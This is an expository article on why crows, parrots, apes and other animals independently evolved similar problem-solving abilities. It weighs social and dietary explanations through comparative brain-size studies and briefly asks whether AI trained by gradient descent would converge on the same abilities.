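# The selection pressures behind convergent animal intelligence, and whether AI should share the result

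## Which animals converged, on what abilities, and how a selection pressure is inferred

Several groups of large-brained animals, including crows, parrots, apes and dolphins, have similar problem-solving abilities that their last common ancestors almost certainly lacked. Biologists call this separate evolution of similar traits convergence. The usual explanation is that these animals faced similar problems. A selection pressure is a feature of an animal's life that causes animals with some heritable variants to leave more offspring than animals with others. Biologists have proposed that living in groups, finding food, handling objects, changeable surroundings and learning from others were pressures that favoured intelligence. The explanation also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because artificial networks acquire their abilities through training rather than through survival and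 reproduction.

### The lineages

Corvids are the crow family, about 120 species of crows, ravens, rooks, jackdaws, magpies and jays. Parrots, the other birds on the list, include cockatoos and the kea, a mountain parrot of New Zealand. Among mammals, most of the evidence comes from the great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orang-utans) and some monkeys, especially capuchins. Toothed whales, which include dolphins and sperm whales, also have a strong claim to be on the list. Elephants are usually on it too, though fewer experimenters have worked with them.

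The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025); older papers put the split at 280 or 300 million. Apes and whales are both mammals, and parrots are fairly close relatives of the songbirds, which include corvids, so resemblances within either class could partly come from a more recent common ancestor. The comparison between crows and apes is cleaner, and most of the case for convergence depends on it.

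### Four abilities

Emery and Clayton (2004), in *The Mentality of Crows*, argued that corvids and apes share a "tool kit" of four abilities: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (planning for the future). These abilities form the convergent cognitive profile, the set that researchers report in several large-brained lineages.

The best-known evidence for causal reasoning comes from Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. Food sat in a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical tube, and Betty's mate had taken the hooked wire needed to lift it out. Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up. Wire was a new material to her, and Emery and Clayton interpret the result as some appreciation of mechanical cause. One bird is weak evidence, but later experiments tested more crows and did so more systematically. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to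 Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014), Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows tubes in which food floated out of reach. The crows dropped stones into water rather than sand, and chose sinking objects over floating ones and solid objects over hollow ones. They failed when success depended on the width of the tube, and when they were given a counterintuitive U-shaped apparatus. The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that kea also prefer water to sand, but could not reliably tell a tube that leaked too low from one that would still work.

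As an example of flexibility, Emery and Clayton pointed to western scrub jays, which hide food and recover it later. The jays hid crickets, which they prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. Before they could recover either food, they learned that crickets rot sooner than they had expected. When they were able to recover the food, they searched for the peanuts. They had applied new information to an earlier memory rather than just repeating what had worked last time.

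Imagination, in this literature, means representing a situation that the animal cannot currently perceive. To get meat hanging from a perch on a string, hand-raised ravens had to pull up a length of string, step on it, and repeat this several times. Some did so on the first trial. But each pull visibly brought the meat closer, so the birds may only have been continuing what was working. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, removed this feedback by putting each stage of a problem out of sight of the others. A crow had to pick up a stick, use it to extract a stone from a tube while ignoring a second tube with a useless stick inside, and then drop the stone into a box to release meat. Of the 11 crows that began with this problem, four reached 16 correct trials out of 20 with few errors. Four of eight then solved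 a harder version with shortcuts mixed in, where going through all the stages was a mistake. The birds had needed a lot of training first, and they did worse when the sequence began with a stone.

The strictest of these tests concerns prospection. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) taught crows which of three tools worked which of three devices, then taught them a timetable using only one device. At the test, a crow saw one of the other two devices baited with meat. Five minutes later, in a different compartment, it could choose one of five objects: a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a bit of apple. Ten minutes after that, it got access to the device. The right tool on one trial was a distractor on the next, so a general preference for useful tools would not have helped. One crow chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7,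 and a fourth in 3. A bird choosing at random would get 7 or more right in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 10 trials. Only four of the nine crows that started training reached the test, and Boeckle and colleagues could not entirely exclude some form of associative learning, though they thought it unlikely.

In *Cognition without Cortex* (2016), Güntürkün and Bugnyar compared corvids, parrots and primates skill by skill and found their abilities broadly similar. In tests where an animal can give up food now for better food later, crows and ravens waited for three to six minutes, and capuchins for up to 40 seconds. Critics doubt that similar scores always reflect similar mental processes, which could also weaken inferences about the selection pressures behind them.

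### Why ancestry does not explain the resemblance

Crows and apes probably did not both inherit their abilities from the lizard-like ancestor, because those abilities are scattered across living species. In the hardest level of one standard test, the animal must work out where an object has gone after someone moves it inside a closed container. According to *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* (2024), great apes are the only non-human primates with compelling evidence of passing, while most of the parrots and corvids tested have passed, as have hornbills. Doves and tits stop at a lower level. If the common ancestor had the ability, the lines leading to monkeys, doves and tits must each have lost it. A few separate gains would be a simpler explanation, provided the failures were not caused by tests that suited those species badly.

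Brain anatomy also suggests that intelligence evolved separately in birds and mammals. The mammalian neocortex, the outer sheet that handles much of perception and reasoning, has six layers of cells, while birds have clusters of cells instead. In *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009) compared this to the difference between bird and bat wings, whose construction shows that they evolved separately. A bird's wing extends all the bones of the forelimb, while a bat's wing stretches over its fingers.

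Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 strengthened the argument for convergence. One tracked the development of brain cells in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos. The finished circuits looked alike, but their neurons arose in different places, at different times and in a different order. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) adds that the neurons that process the senses in birds and mammals rely on different sets of genes. But birds and mammals share most of their inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, and chickens, pigeons and rodents all show simple forms of memory for particular events. So the two lineages probably inherited many of the same components and evolved complex brains from them separately.

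Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that must learn its skills breeds later than one born with them. A trait with these drawbacks is unlikely to spread repeatedly by chance, so biologists look for a benefit that crows and apes could both have gained from it. Seed and colleagues found plausible candidates. Chimpanzees eat 328 recorded foods, and rooks eat more than 170 species of plants and animals. Apes must find fruit trees while the fruit is ripe, and many corvids must recover the food they have hidden before it rots. Both live in groups, though most corvids pair for life and chimpanzees do not.

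Limits on how a brain can work might explain why the circuits are alike, but not why selection favoured building them. Some authors, including Güntürkün and Bugnyar, make "comparable selection pressures" part of the definition of convergence. That assumes something that needs evidence, so it is safer to use the word only for the independent evolution of similar traits.

Five hypotheses about the pressure dominate the literature:

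- On the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of living with others selected for intelligence; its best-known form, the social brain hypothesis, ties brain size to group life.
- On the ecological intelligence hypothesis, the demands of finding and obtaining food did so.
- The technical intelligence hypothesis gives that role to handling objects, extracting hidden food and using tools.
- According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behaviour protects animals from environmental change.
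- According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, learning skills from others makes large brains pay and so selects for them.

They do not exclude one another, and Seed and colleagues thought it likely that more than one pressure had shaped both groups.

### How researchers compare brains

Most tests of these hypotheses use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, because brains are easier to measure across thousands of species than abilities are. The simplest measure is absolute size, but a chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a crow's about 10, a difference that fits poorly with the experiments above.

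Relative brain size is brain size compared with what one would expect for an animal's body size. Bigger animals have bigger brains, though less than proportionally, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(brain) = a + b log(body)

Here *a* sets the height of the line and *b* its slope. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) fitted such a line to 2,062 bird species and got a slope of 0.594, so a species with twice the body mass is expected to have a brain about 1.5 times as large. Relative brain size is the residual, which is the logarithm of the actual brain size minus the value on the line. With base-10 logarithms, a residual of 0 means the brain is exactly as heavy as expected, and 0.3 means it is about twice as heavy.

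The wrasse *Thalassoma hardwicke*, which smashes food against a hard surface, and the brown trout make a convenient example because *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) reports brain weights and cell counts for both. The slope for ray-finned fishes is 0.50, and the paper's residuals imply an *a* of about 1.20, with brains in milligrams and bodies in grams.

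| | Wrasse | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 12.1 g | 177 g |
| Brain mass | 133 mg | 355 mg |
| Brain mass expected from the line | 55 mg | 211 mg |
| Residual (base 10) | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Cells in the brain | 117 million | 101 million |

For the wrasse, the expected log brain mass is 1.20 + 0.50 × log(12.1) = 1.74, which gives an expected brain mass of 10^1.74, or 55. The wrasse's actual brain is 2.4 times as heavy as expected, while the trout's is 1.7 times as heavy as expected. The wrasse therefore has the larger brain in relative terms, although the trout's is heavier in absolute terms.

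Another approach, shown in the last row of the table, is to count cells, ideally only neurons. This most affects how birds compare with other animals. Parrot and songbird brains have, on average, about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, so some crows and parrots match some primates in the number of neurons in the pallium, the region that includes the neocortex in mammals. Researchers still dispute how well any of these measures tracks intelligence.

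Relative brain size also depends on the line used to predict brain size from body size. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found across 4,679 animal species that this line flattens in large animals. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms. A straight line predicts about 12, which makes the brain look small for the whale's body, while the curve predicts about 7.

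### From a correlation to a pressure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether birds that live in larger groups have larger brains for their size. An ordinary regression treats every species as a separate piece of evidence. But twenty species of crow may have large brains and large flocks simply because one ancestor had both, and then the twenty record a single evolutionary event. Phylogenetic regression is a regression across species that allows for relatives resembling each other through shared descent. In outline:

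1. The researcher collects brain size, body size and group size for each species, along with a family tree whose branch lengths represent time.
2. For every pair of species, the tree gives the share of its history that the two spent as one lineage. Two species that split 5 million years ago, in a tree 50 million years deep, shared 45 of the 50. If traits drift at random along the branches, the two species' departures from the fitted line should correlate at 0.9.
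3. A number called lambda, normally between 0 and 1, scales all these expected correlations to fit the data. At 0, relatives are no more alike than strangers. Fristoe and Botero got 0.87 for bird brains, which would lower the 0.9 to 0.78.
4. The regression then estimates its coefficients as (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y, where *y* holds the log brain sizes, *X* the predictors and *V* the expected correlations. In effect, a cluster of near-identical relatives counts for little more than one species.

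Correcting for shared ancestry can make only a small difference. When Fristoe and Botero fitted a line relating brain size to body size in birds, they got a slope of 0.563 from ordinary regression and 0.594 from phylogenetic regression. The second figure is an average over 1,000 versions of the evolutionary tree, because the true tree is unknown.

If group size still predicts brain size after all this, the two have tended to change together along the branches of the evolutionary tree. That could be because group life selected for larger brains, because larger brains came first and made larger groups manageable, or because a rich diet supplied the energy for both. Seed and colleagues raised the same problem for animals that dig or prise out hidden food. The habit may have driven brain growth, or it may be something that an already clever animal can do. A correlation is still a reason to take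 a proposed pressure seriously, and a hypothesis becomes more doubtful when a correlation it predicts is missing. Convergence helps a little, because researchers who find a correlation in primates can look for it again in birds, whose evolutionary history is largely independent.

### The question for artificial networks

Artificial networks get their abilities differently from animals. Gradient descent trains them by repeatedly adjusting their parameters, the numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs, to reduce a measured error. At each step, a computer calculates how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly, then adjusts all the parameters by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error most.

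Like natural selection, this training procedure accumulates small improvements without foresight. But it improves performance on a training objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and the network never has to find food, keep allies or leave offspring. If group life, foraging or a changing climate made crows and apes flexible planners, is there reason to expect the same four abilities from a system that faced none of these pressures?

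## Living with others as a pressure for intelligence

The social intelligence hypothesis grew partly out of Alison Jolly's fieldwork in Madagascar, which found that wild lemurs lived in groups much like those of monkeys but were far worse than monkeys at handling objects. In *Lemur Social Behavior and Primate Intelligence* (1966), Jolly suggested that group life came first and that primates developed their intelligence within it. Ten years later, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made the general case in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) credits Humphrey's paper with giving rise to the research that followed. Humphrey had watched gorillas and thought they needed little intelligence to find food but a great deal to live with one another. He compared social life to chess, where every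 move changes the position and the other player then replies.

### Rivals, partners and predators

Later authors disagreed about which part of social life is so demanding. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten emphasised outwitting rivals, and called the resulting skills Machiavellian intelligence. In one case they recorded, a young baboon came across an adult female digging up a root and screamed as if she had attacked it. The youngster's mother chased the female away, and the youngster ate the root. The youngster may have understood what its mother would believe, or it may only have learned that screaming near an adult with food tends to get it the food.

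Another version emphasises keeping bonds and gives deception a much smaller role. An ally that helps in fights or a mate that helps raise young is valuable, and an animal that notices its partner's condition and adjusts to it should keep the partnership going.

Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is about holding a whole group together. Primates live in groups largely for protection against predators, but groups tend to break up. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) explains that a larger group uses up food faster and has to travel further each day. Its members differ in size, age and reproductive state, so they need to feed and rest at different times, and the strain of staying together rises. Grooming, coalitions and the policing of fights help keep the group intact. On this account, group size is only a convenient proxy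 for the difficulty of managing relationships under that strain.

The three versions lead to different expectations. Outwitting others should matter most where many animals compete for the same food or mates. Keeping bonds could be as demanding for a bird with one lifelong partner as for a monkey in a troop of fifty. If holding the group together is the main problem, brain size should rise with the danger from predators. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford, in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, add pressure from rivals outside the group, which would affect even animals that live alone.

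### Why the problem keeps getting harder

A fruit tree does not start hiding its fruit because a monkey has learned where it grows. Another monkey might. This is the main reason for expecting social life to push intelligence further than other problems do:

1. Some animals are slightly better than others at predicting what their companions will do, and part of the difference is heritable.
2. The better predictors win more food, mates and support, and leave more offspring.
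3. Over generations their descendants become common, so each animal now faces companions that predict, conceal and retaliate better than their ancestors did.
4. A level of skill that was once an advantage is now only average, and selection favours still more.

The process stops when the drawbacks of a larger brain outweigh the benefits of the extra skill. Researchers have since set off similar arms races among artificial agents.

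The argument is strongest for competition, because coordinating with a partner may become easier as that partner gets better at reading signals. Hahn, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness*, note that repeated dealings with the same partner could reduce uncertainty and so lower the mental demands. If the argument is about maintaining bonds, it therefore needs another reason for brains to keep growing, such as the large benefit to a pair that raises its young well.

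Group size also adds to the difficulty. A group of *n* animals contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each animal can pair with n−1 others and n(n−1) counts every pair twice.

| Group size | An animal's own relationships | Relationships among the others | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| 50 | 49 | 1,176 | 1,225 |

When a group grows from 5 animals to 50, the number of relationships each animal has multiplies by about 12, but the number among the other animals multiplies by 196. The relationships among others matter when, for example, a monkey is about to threaten a rival whose ally is sitting nearby. *Testing relationship recognition in wild jackdaws (Corvus monedula)* makes the same point about groups with lasting relationships, where an animal that knows who is close to whom can better predict how an encounter will turn out. But the last column is an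 upper limit on what an animal might need to track, since many pairs in a large group hardly interact and an animal might get by with a rule such as "avoid that family".

### Group size and the primate brain

In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar compared group size with the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Across 36 genera of primates, the ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in group size, with both on logarithmic scales. Dunbar proposed that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can manage. If so, selection should favour a larger neocortex in species that need larger groups, but the correlation alone cannot show whether larger groups or larger neocortices came first.

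Several later analyses of primates found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Shultz and Dunbar reviewed 44 published analyses and traced much of the conflict to the choice of brain measure. Social and cooperative behaviour was consistently associated with absolute brain volume, neocortex size and neocortex ratio, while diet was associated with relative brain size. Support for the social brain hypothesis therefore depends on which measure best reflects intelligence, which is disputed. They also found that innovation, tool use, extracting hidden food, deception, coalitions and learning from others tend to occur together across primates. If so, it may be hard to separate social pressures from technical ones.

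Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, tried to establish the order of events. The study compared 31 pairs of living primates to see whether differences in relative brain size were associated with differences in group size, diet and danger from predators. Danger was measured by how much a species lives on the ground, where there are fewer trees to escape into. Counts of kills would be misleading because they leave out the attacks that living in a group prevented.

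The brain differences clustered around zero in pairs where both species were equally ground-living, but departed significantly from zero where one was more ground-living. Relative brain size also correlated with group size (0.61) and with the amount of fruit in the diet (0.42). Dunbar compared the six possible causal orders of group size, brain size and body size, and the only statistically significant one was that group size predicted brain size, which predicted body size. Dunbar concludes that predators made larger groups necessary and larger groups made larger brains necessary, while fruit supplied the energy, which would make diet a condition for brain growth rather than its cause.

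This is the most complete version of the predator argument, but the causal part is weaker than the correlations. The model that compared causal orders left out predation and diet, so it did not test the whole chain at once. It also used only living species, in which nobody can observe what changed first. Ground-living primates meet new foods and more loose objects as well as more predators. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn analyzed the same species in 1999 and found no link between relative brain size and group size. The link appeared when Dunbar used newer figures for group size, so the result depends on the group-size data.

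### Why birds need a different version

Group size does not explain intelligence in birds well. According to Hahn and colleagues' summary of the evidence, avian brain size does not seem to rise with the number of social connections, but several analyses link it to long-term pair bonds. Living in a large flock may require little intelligence if the birds do not need to know one another. A pair that raises chicks together has to agree on when to build, incubate and feed, and each bird loses if the other does its part badly. This explanation would fit corvids, which form lifelong pairs.

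Even this link is disputed. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley cite a large analysis that found no relationship between mating system and brain size in birds. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 1,886 bird species in which foraging and chick development predicted brain size better than social life did.

Hahn and colleagues tested the idea in wild jackdaws in Cornwall. They filmed pairs inside nest boxes and scored the strength of each bond from the birds' time together, contact, preening and calls. Scores during incubation were fairly consistent from year to year. While a male was away, the researchers also played his incubating partner the sound of a strange male at the nest, which is a serious threat because such males attack females. They measured how much the male's behaviour towards his partner changed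 after he returned. Across 33 pairs, including six that had experienced a real attack, males in stronger bonds changed their behaviour more. The researchers found no change in the females' calls that explained this, so these males may have noticed something subtle. Alternatively, males in weaker bonds may have noticed just as much but not reacted.

But among the 47 or 48 pairs with breeding records, those with stronger bonds did not raise more or heavier fledglings. Hahn and colleagues could not measure whether the adults or their young survived longer, and a close bond may take time away from other useful relationships. Still, there is no direct evidence yet that selection favours strong bonds in jackdaws, the kind of bird the pair-bond version was meant to explain.

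If chimpanzees became intelligent by managing dozens of relationships and crows by managing one very well, then "social life" refers to two rather different pressures, which also complicates the explanation of convergence.

### Testing behaviour instead of brains

Group size and brain size do not correlate among lemurs, so researchers can separate their effects. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested six species at the Duke Lemur Center in North Carolina. In the wild, the average group size of these species ranges from 3 (mongoose lemurs) to about 16 (ring-tailed lemurs).

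In the social task, a lemur could take food from in front of one of two people. One could see the food and would snatch it away. The other had turned away or wore a band over the eyes. Sixty lemurs, ten from each species, chose the person who could not see on 68% of trials when that person's back was turned and 62% when the person faced sideways. They performed at chance when the person wore the eye band. Species that live in larger groups did better, and each additional group member was associated with a score about 1.65 percentage points higher. Ring-tailed lemurs averaged 75% correct, and ruffed lemurs, which live in groups of about five, averaged 48%.

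The non-social task measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. Food lay inside a transparent cylinder, and the lemur had to reach in through an open end instead of reaching straight for the food. Group size did not predict success on this task, and brain size did not predict success on either task.

The social result rests on six data points, one per species. Without the ring-tailed lemurs, the link with group size held only when the person's back was turned. Captive lemurs tend to live in groups typical of their species, so the ring-tailed lemurs may have learned more about competitors during their lives without having evolved any special skill. Lemurs usually fight one on one, without allies, so most of the relationships in the table above may not matter much to them.

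If the result is right, the hypothesis has trouble explaining the convergent cognitive profile, because social life would have made lemurs better only at social problems. Bending a wire and planning which tool to take are not social problems, so the hypothesis can explain these abilities only if social pressure improves thinking in general.

Australian magpies, which despite their name are not corvids, provide evidence that living with others might favour intelligence. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley tested wild birds from 14 groups of 3 to 12 around Perth. Four tasks measured each bird's inhibitory control and its ability to learn which colour marked food, relearn this after the colours switched, and remember where food was. None of the tasks was social, and the researchers tested the birds away from others, according to the University of Western Australia's *magpies are no bird brains* (2018).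 Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and birds from larger groups did better overall. Differences in food intake, body size or fear of new objects did not explain this. Females that scored higher also bred more successfully.

This looks like selection, but the ability must also be heritable to evolve. The researchers retested young magpies 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest, and the link with group size emerged only as the birds got older. Scimex's *Smart magpies are thanks to nurture more than nature* describes a later study that compared mothers with their offspring on a learning task and found little evidence that performance was heritable. Young birds from larger groups did learn faster, so growing up in a larger group seems to improve magpies' learning within their lifetimes. Past selection may have favoured birds whose brains respond to company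 in this way, but differences between living magpies do not show that it did. The four tasks also did not test causal reasoning, imagination or planning.

Aggression may also help explain how group living affects intelligence. *Mean magpies have nothing to squawk about* (University of Western Australia, 2024) reports that magpies that were aggressive towards their own group tended to perform worse. A bird that can take food by force may have less need to learn. This finding counts against the idea that the most competitive individuals are the cleverest, though competition could still make the losing birds cleverer.

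Ma and colleagues compared two wild populations of the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus brevis*, which shelters in empty snail shells in Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells lie close together, and each fish had on average 5.9 neighbours within half a metre. At the other site, 14 kilometres away, shells are scarce and each fish had on average 0.9 neighbours, usually its mate. Fish at the crowded site interacted about seven times as often but fed at the same rate. The researchers measured the brains of 19 fish from the crowded site and 24 from the sparse one. At average body size, fish from the crowded site had brains about 17% larger. Their telencephalon, a front region involved in social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain.

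Ma and colleagues compared only one site of each kind, so any other difference between the two could explain the result, including predators, which they did not measure. The difference in brain size may not be genetic, since fish brains change readily with experience. It is also possible that larger-brained fish cope better with crowds. Most fish at the sparse site lived in breeding pairs, while the crowded ones formed no stable groups. This is some evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which keeping a close bond is the hardest part of social life, since that version predicts larger brains in the paired fish.

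### Pooling the evidence

Each of these studies is open to doubt, but a broader analysis also supports the hypothesis that social life favours intelligence. In *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) combined 584 results from 103 studies of animals in 17 taxonomic orders. They found support in comparisons between species, comparisons within species and studies of development. The strength of the effect did not differ significantly between studies of brains and studies of behaviour, or between captive and wild animals. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one odd measure or one well-studied group.

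The social effect could still come from publication bias. If studies that find no effect of social life go unpublished, the average of the published ones will be too high, however many there are. Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, in *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, re-examined 28 papers that pooled results on animal cognition, including the one by Speechley and colleagues. Of 31 pooled averages that had been statistically significant, 18 were no longer significant after correction for publication bias. After correction, a typical individual study had only about a 9% chance of detecting the effect it was looking for. When studies are that weak, the ones that reach significance usually exaggerate the effect. These figures cover the whole field, so they do not show that the social effect in particular would vanish.

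The developmental studies have another weakness. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley point out that some experiments compare animals reared in company with animals reared alone. Isolation stresses social animals, and stress can harm a developing brain. If a rat reared alone learns poorly, the cause may be stress rather than a lack of social problems to solve.

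## Finding food as a pressure for intelligence

Humphrey had watched mountain gorillas, which live mostly on leaves and stems and seldom have to search for them. Ripe fruit is harder to find, and the ecological intelligence hypothesis holds that this kind of difficulty selected for intelligence in the primates that live on it. The anthropologist Katharine Milton, who began working on this in the 1970s according to Scientific American, compared howler monkeys and spider monkeys, which share the forests of Panama. Howler monkeys eat a lot of leaves, while spider monkeys eat mostly fruit. The two weigh about the same, but a spider monkey's brain is roughly twice as heavy as a howler's.

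### Two ways fruit could enlarge a brain

A tropical tree may carry ripe fruit for only a few weeks a year, and the next fruiting tree may be far away. A monkey that remembers where the trees are and roughly when each one ripens can go straight to its next meal. A forgetful monkey wastes energy searching and arrives after others have eaten. If differences in memory are partly heritable and better-fed monkeys raise more young, selection favours better memory.

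Fruit also supplies energy. Dunbar estimates that brain tissue uses about 20 times as much energy as other body tissue. Leaves are a poor source of that energy because gut bacteria must ferment them, and a leaf-eater with a full stomach has to stop feeding until they finish. A fruit-eater might therefore have a larger brain because it needs one or because its diet provides enough energy to support one.

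A simple model shows why a correlation between fruit and brain size cannot distinguish between these explanations. Let *s* be brain size, let the benefit of a brain be *a* ln(*s*), so that each extra gram helps slightly less than the last, and let the burden of feeding it be *ks*. Benefit minus burden is greatest when *s* = *a*/*k*. The best brain size therefore rises by 25% if fruit makes memory more valuable and raises *a* by 25%, but also if fruit only makes energy easier to get and lowers *k* by a fifth. Easier access to energy favors a larger brain only if the brain is useful for something, which in the second case could be social life.

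### Diet against group size in primates

Alex DeCasien began by trying to resolve a contradiction between two earlier studies of primate brain size. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, the other in species where several males and several females live and mate together, and both were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. DeCasien notes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that the two studies had used different species.

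In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) used a much larger sample, which later authors list as 144 species. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, while mating system, social system and group size did not. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to IBTimes UK's *What primates eat predicts how big their brains will be*.

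The result was less stable than that figure suggests. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, ran the same analysis on two collections of field data, each covering just over 100 species. They used the same brain volumes both times, so only the field data differed. The predictors were group size, home range (the area an animal uses), whether the species eats mainly leaves, whether it is active by day, and whether it lives on the ground.

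| Species included | Predictors of brain size, dataset 1 | Predictors of brain size, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All available | Home range, activity by day | Home range |
| The same species in both | Diet | Home range |
| Different species in each | Diet | None |
| Only those in an older brain collection | Group size and diet | Group size and diet |

The last row comes from comparing whole models, because no single predictor was significant in that small sample. Much of the evidence for the social brain hypothesis had come from the older collection, which Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981.

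The effects were also small. Body size alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73% in the other, and adding all five predictors raised this to 80% and 75%. By the paper's estimates, a species with ten times the home range of another would have a brain 6% larger in the first dataset and 10% larger in the second.

One reason for the instability is that group size and home range vary within a species. Groups of yellow baboons ranged from 8 to 44 animals within one population, and home ranges differ about a hundredfold between baboon populations. An analysis that uses one number per species therefore depends heavily on which populations researchers happened to study. Home range was the most consistent predictor, but Powell and colleagues warned against treating it as the true cause, because fruit-eaters tend to range widely, which makes the effects of diet and home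 range hard to separate.

In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that social and ecological factors could both help explain brain size in primates. They compared models of brain size in 83 species using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra predictors. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than 6 is strong evidence for the lower-scoring model. The best social model scored −184.2. The best ecological model, which used the number of food types a species eats, scored −190.8.

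The best model overall included the number of food types, group size, gestation length, lifespan and weaning age. In that model, each additional food type went with a brain about 5% larger, and each doubling of group size with one about 3% larger. Going from one food type to six would add about 28% to brain size, while going from a solitary life to a group of 50 would add about 18%. The ecological effect was larger, but the social effect was not negligible. The evidence for including group size was weak, because a model without it did about as well.

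The same authors found a different pattern in parts of the brain. Diet and home range predicted the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, and no social measure appeared in the best model. But fruit-eaters had a relatively smaller neocortex than leaf-eaters, the opposite of what one would expect if finding fruit had enlarged it.

Carnivores should be a useful independent test because many of them live alone. Across 85 species, Chambers and colleagues found no reliable link between brain size and either group size or social cohesion. The best ecological and social models of whole-brain size scored almost the same. Home range predicted the size of the cerebellum, a region involved in movement and possibly spatial memory, but the link was no longer significant after a slight change to the model. These results weaken the social hypothesis in carnivores and give the ecological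 one little support.

### Allowing for evolutionary history

Ordinary phylogenetic regression compares each species' brain with its present diet, as if brains adjusted at once. A monkey whose ancestors switched to leaves recently may still have a fruit-eater's brain. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, therefore used a model in which brain size moves gradually towards an optimum set by the animal's way of life:

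expected change per unit of time = α(θ − y)

Here *y* is the logarithm of brain size, θ is the optimum and α is the speed of adaptation. The time to cover half the distance to the optimum is ln(2)/α. The model also includes random change and a direct effect of body size. The researchers reconstructed when each lineage changed its diet or mating system, so that a long history of leaf-eating counted for more than a short one.

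Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Brains tended to grow fastest in some of the more complex mating systems. Group size had a slightly negative effect, which came from lemurs and their relatives. The estimated half-life, the time a species takes to evolve halfway to its optimum, was longer than the 73-million-year history in the model, so most species would still be far from their optimum. This estimate was very uncertain.

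Monkeys and apes probably descend from a fruit-eating ancestor, so the difference in relative brain size between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters seems to come mainly from brains becoming relatively smaller in lineages that turned to leaves. This reverses the usual explanation, that eating fruit made brains larger. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that the leaf-eaters put their energy into a larger gut, and note that finding fruit could have kept brains large in the lineages that went on eating it. Leaf-eaters have both less energy to spare and less to remember, so it remains unclear which of the two explains their smaller brains.

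### Whether diet is only the fuel

Dunbar and Susanne Shultz regard diet as a constraint on brain size. They think group life made larger brains necessary and fruit only supplied the energy for them. Dunbar argues that two analyses that found no link between group size and brain size tested what limits brain size, not what selects for larger brains.

The argument fits the model above, with social life raising *a* and fruit lowering *k*. It also points to a real statistical problem. If larger groups led to larger brains, and larger brains led to a fruit diet, then diet would be a consequence of brain size, and controlling for it would make the effect of group size look weaker. But that effect should not vanish unless diet reflects brain size almost perfectly, and a yes-or-no record of leaf-eating certainly does not. If the constraint argument is right, group size should therefore still show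 some effect in large samples. In most of Powell's analyses, it showed little or none.

Powell and colleagues add that if energy were the main issue, diet should predict brain size better than home range does, but they found the opposite. This objection is weaker because their measure of diet was crude and home range partly reflects how much fruit an animal eats.

The choice of species is a more serious problem for the constraint argument. Dunbar's 2026 comparison of 31 pairs of primates, which concluded that group size drove brain size, used the Stephan collection, the only sample in which Powell and colleagues had also found a role for group size. Dunbar chose it because it gives brain and body weights from the same animals, while the skull volumes in larger datasets overstate brain size by 5 to 10%. But better measurements do not make a small set of species representative. Shultz and Dunbar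 had traced much of the conflict between studies to the choice of brain measure, yet Powell and colleagues recovered the group-size effect by changing only the species. Diet may well limit brain size, but the evidence that group size supplied the pressure depends too much on the choice of species to support the rest of the argument.

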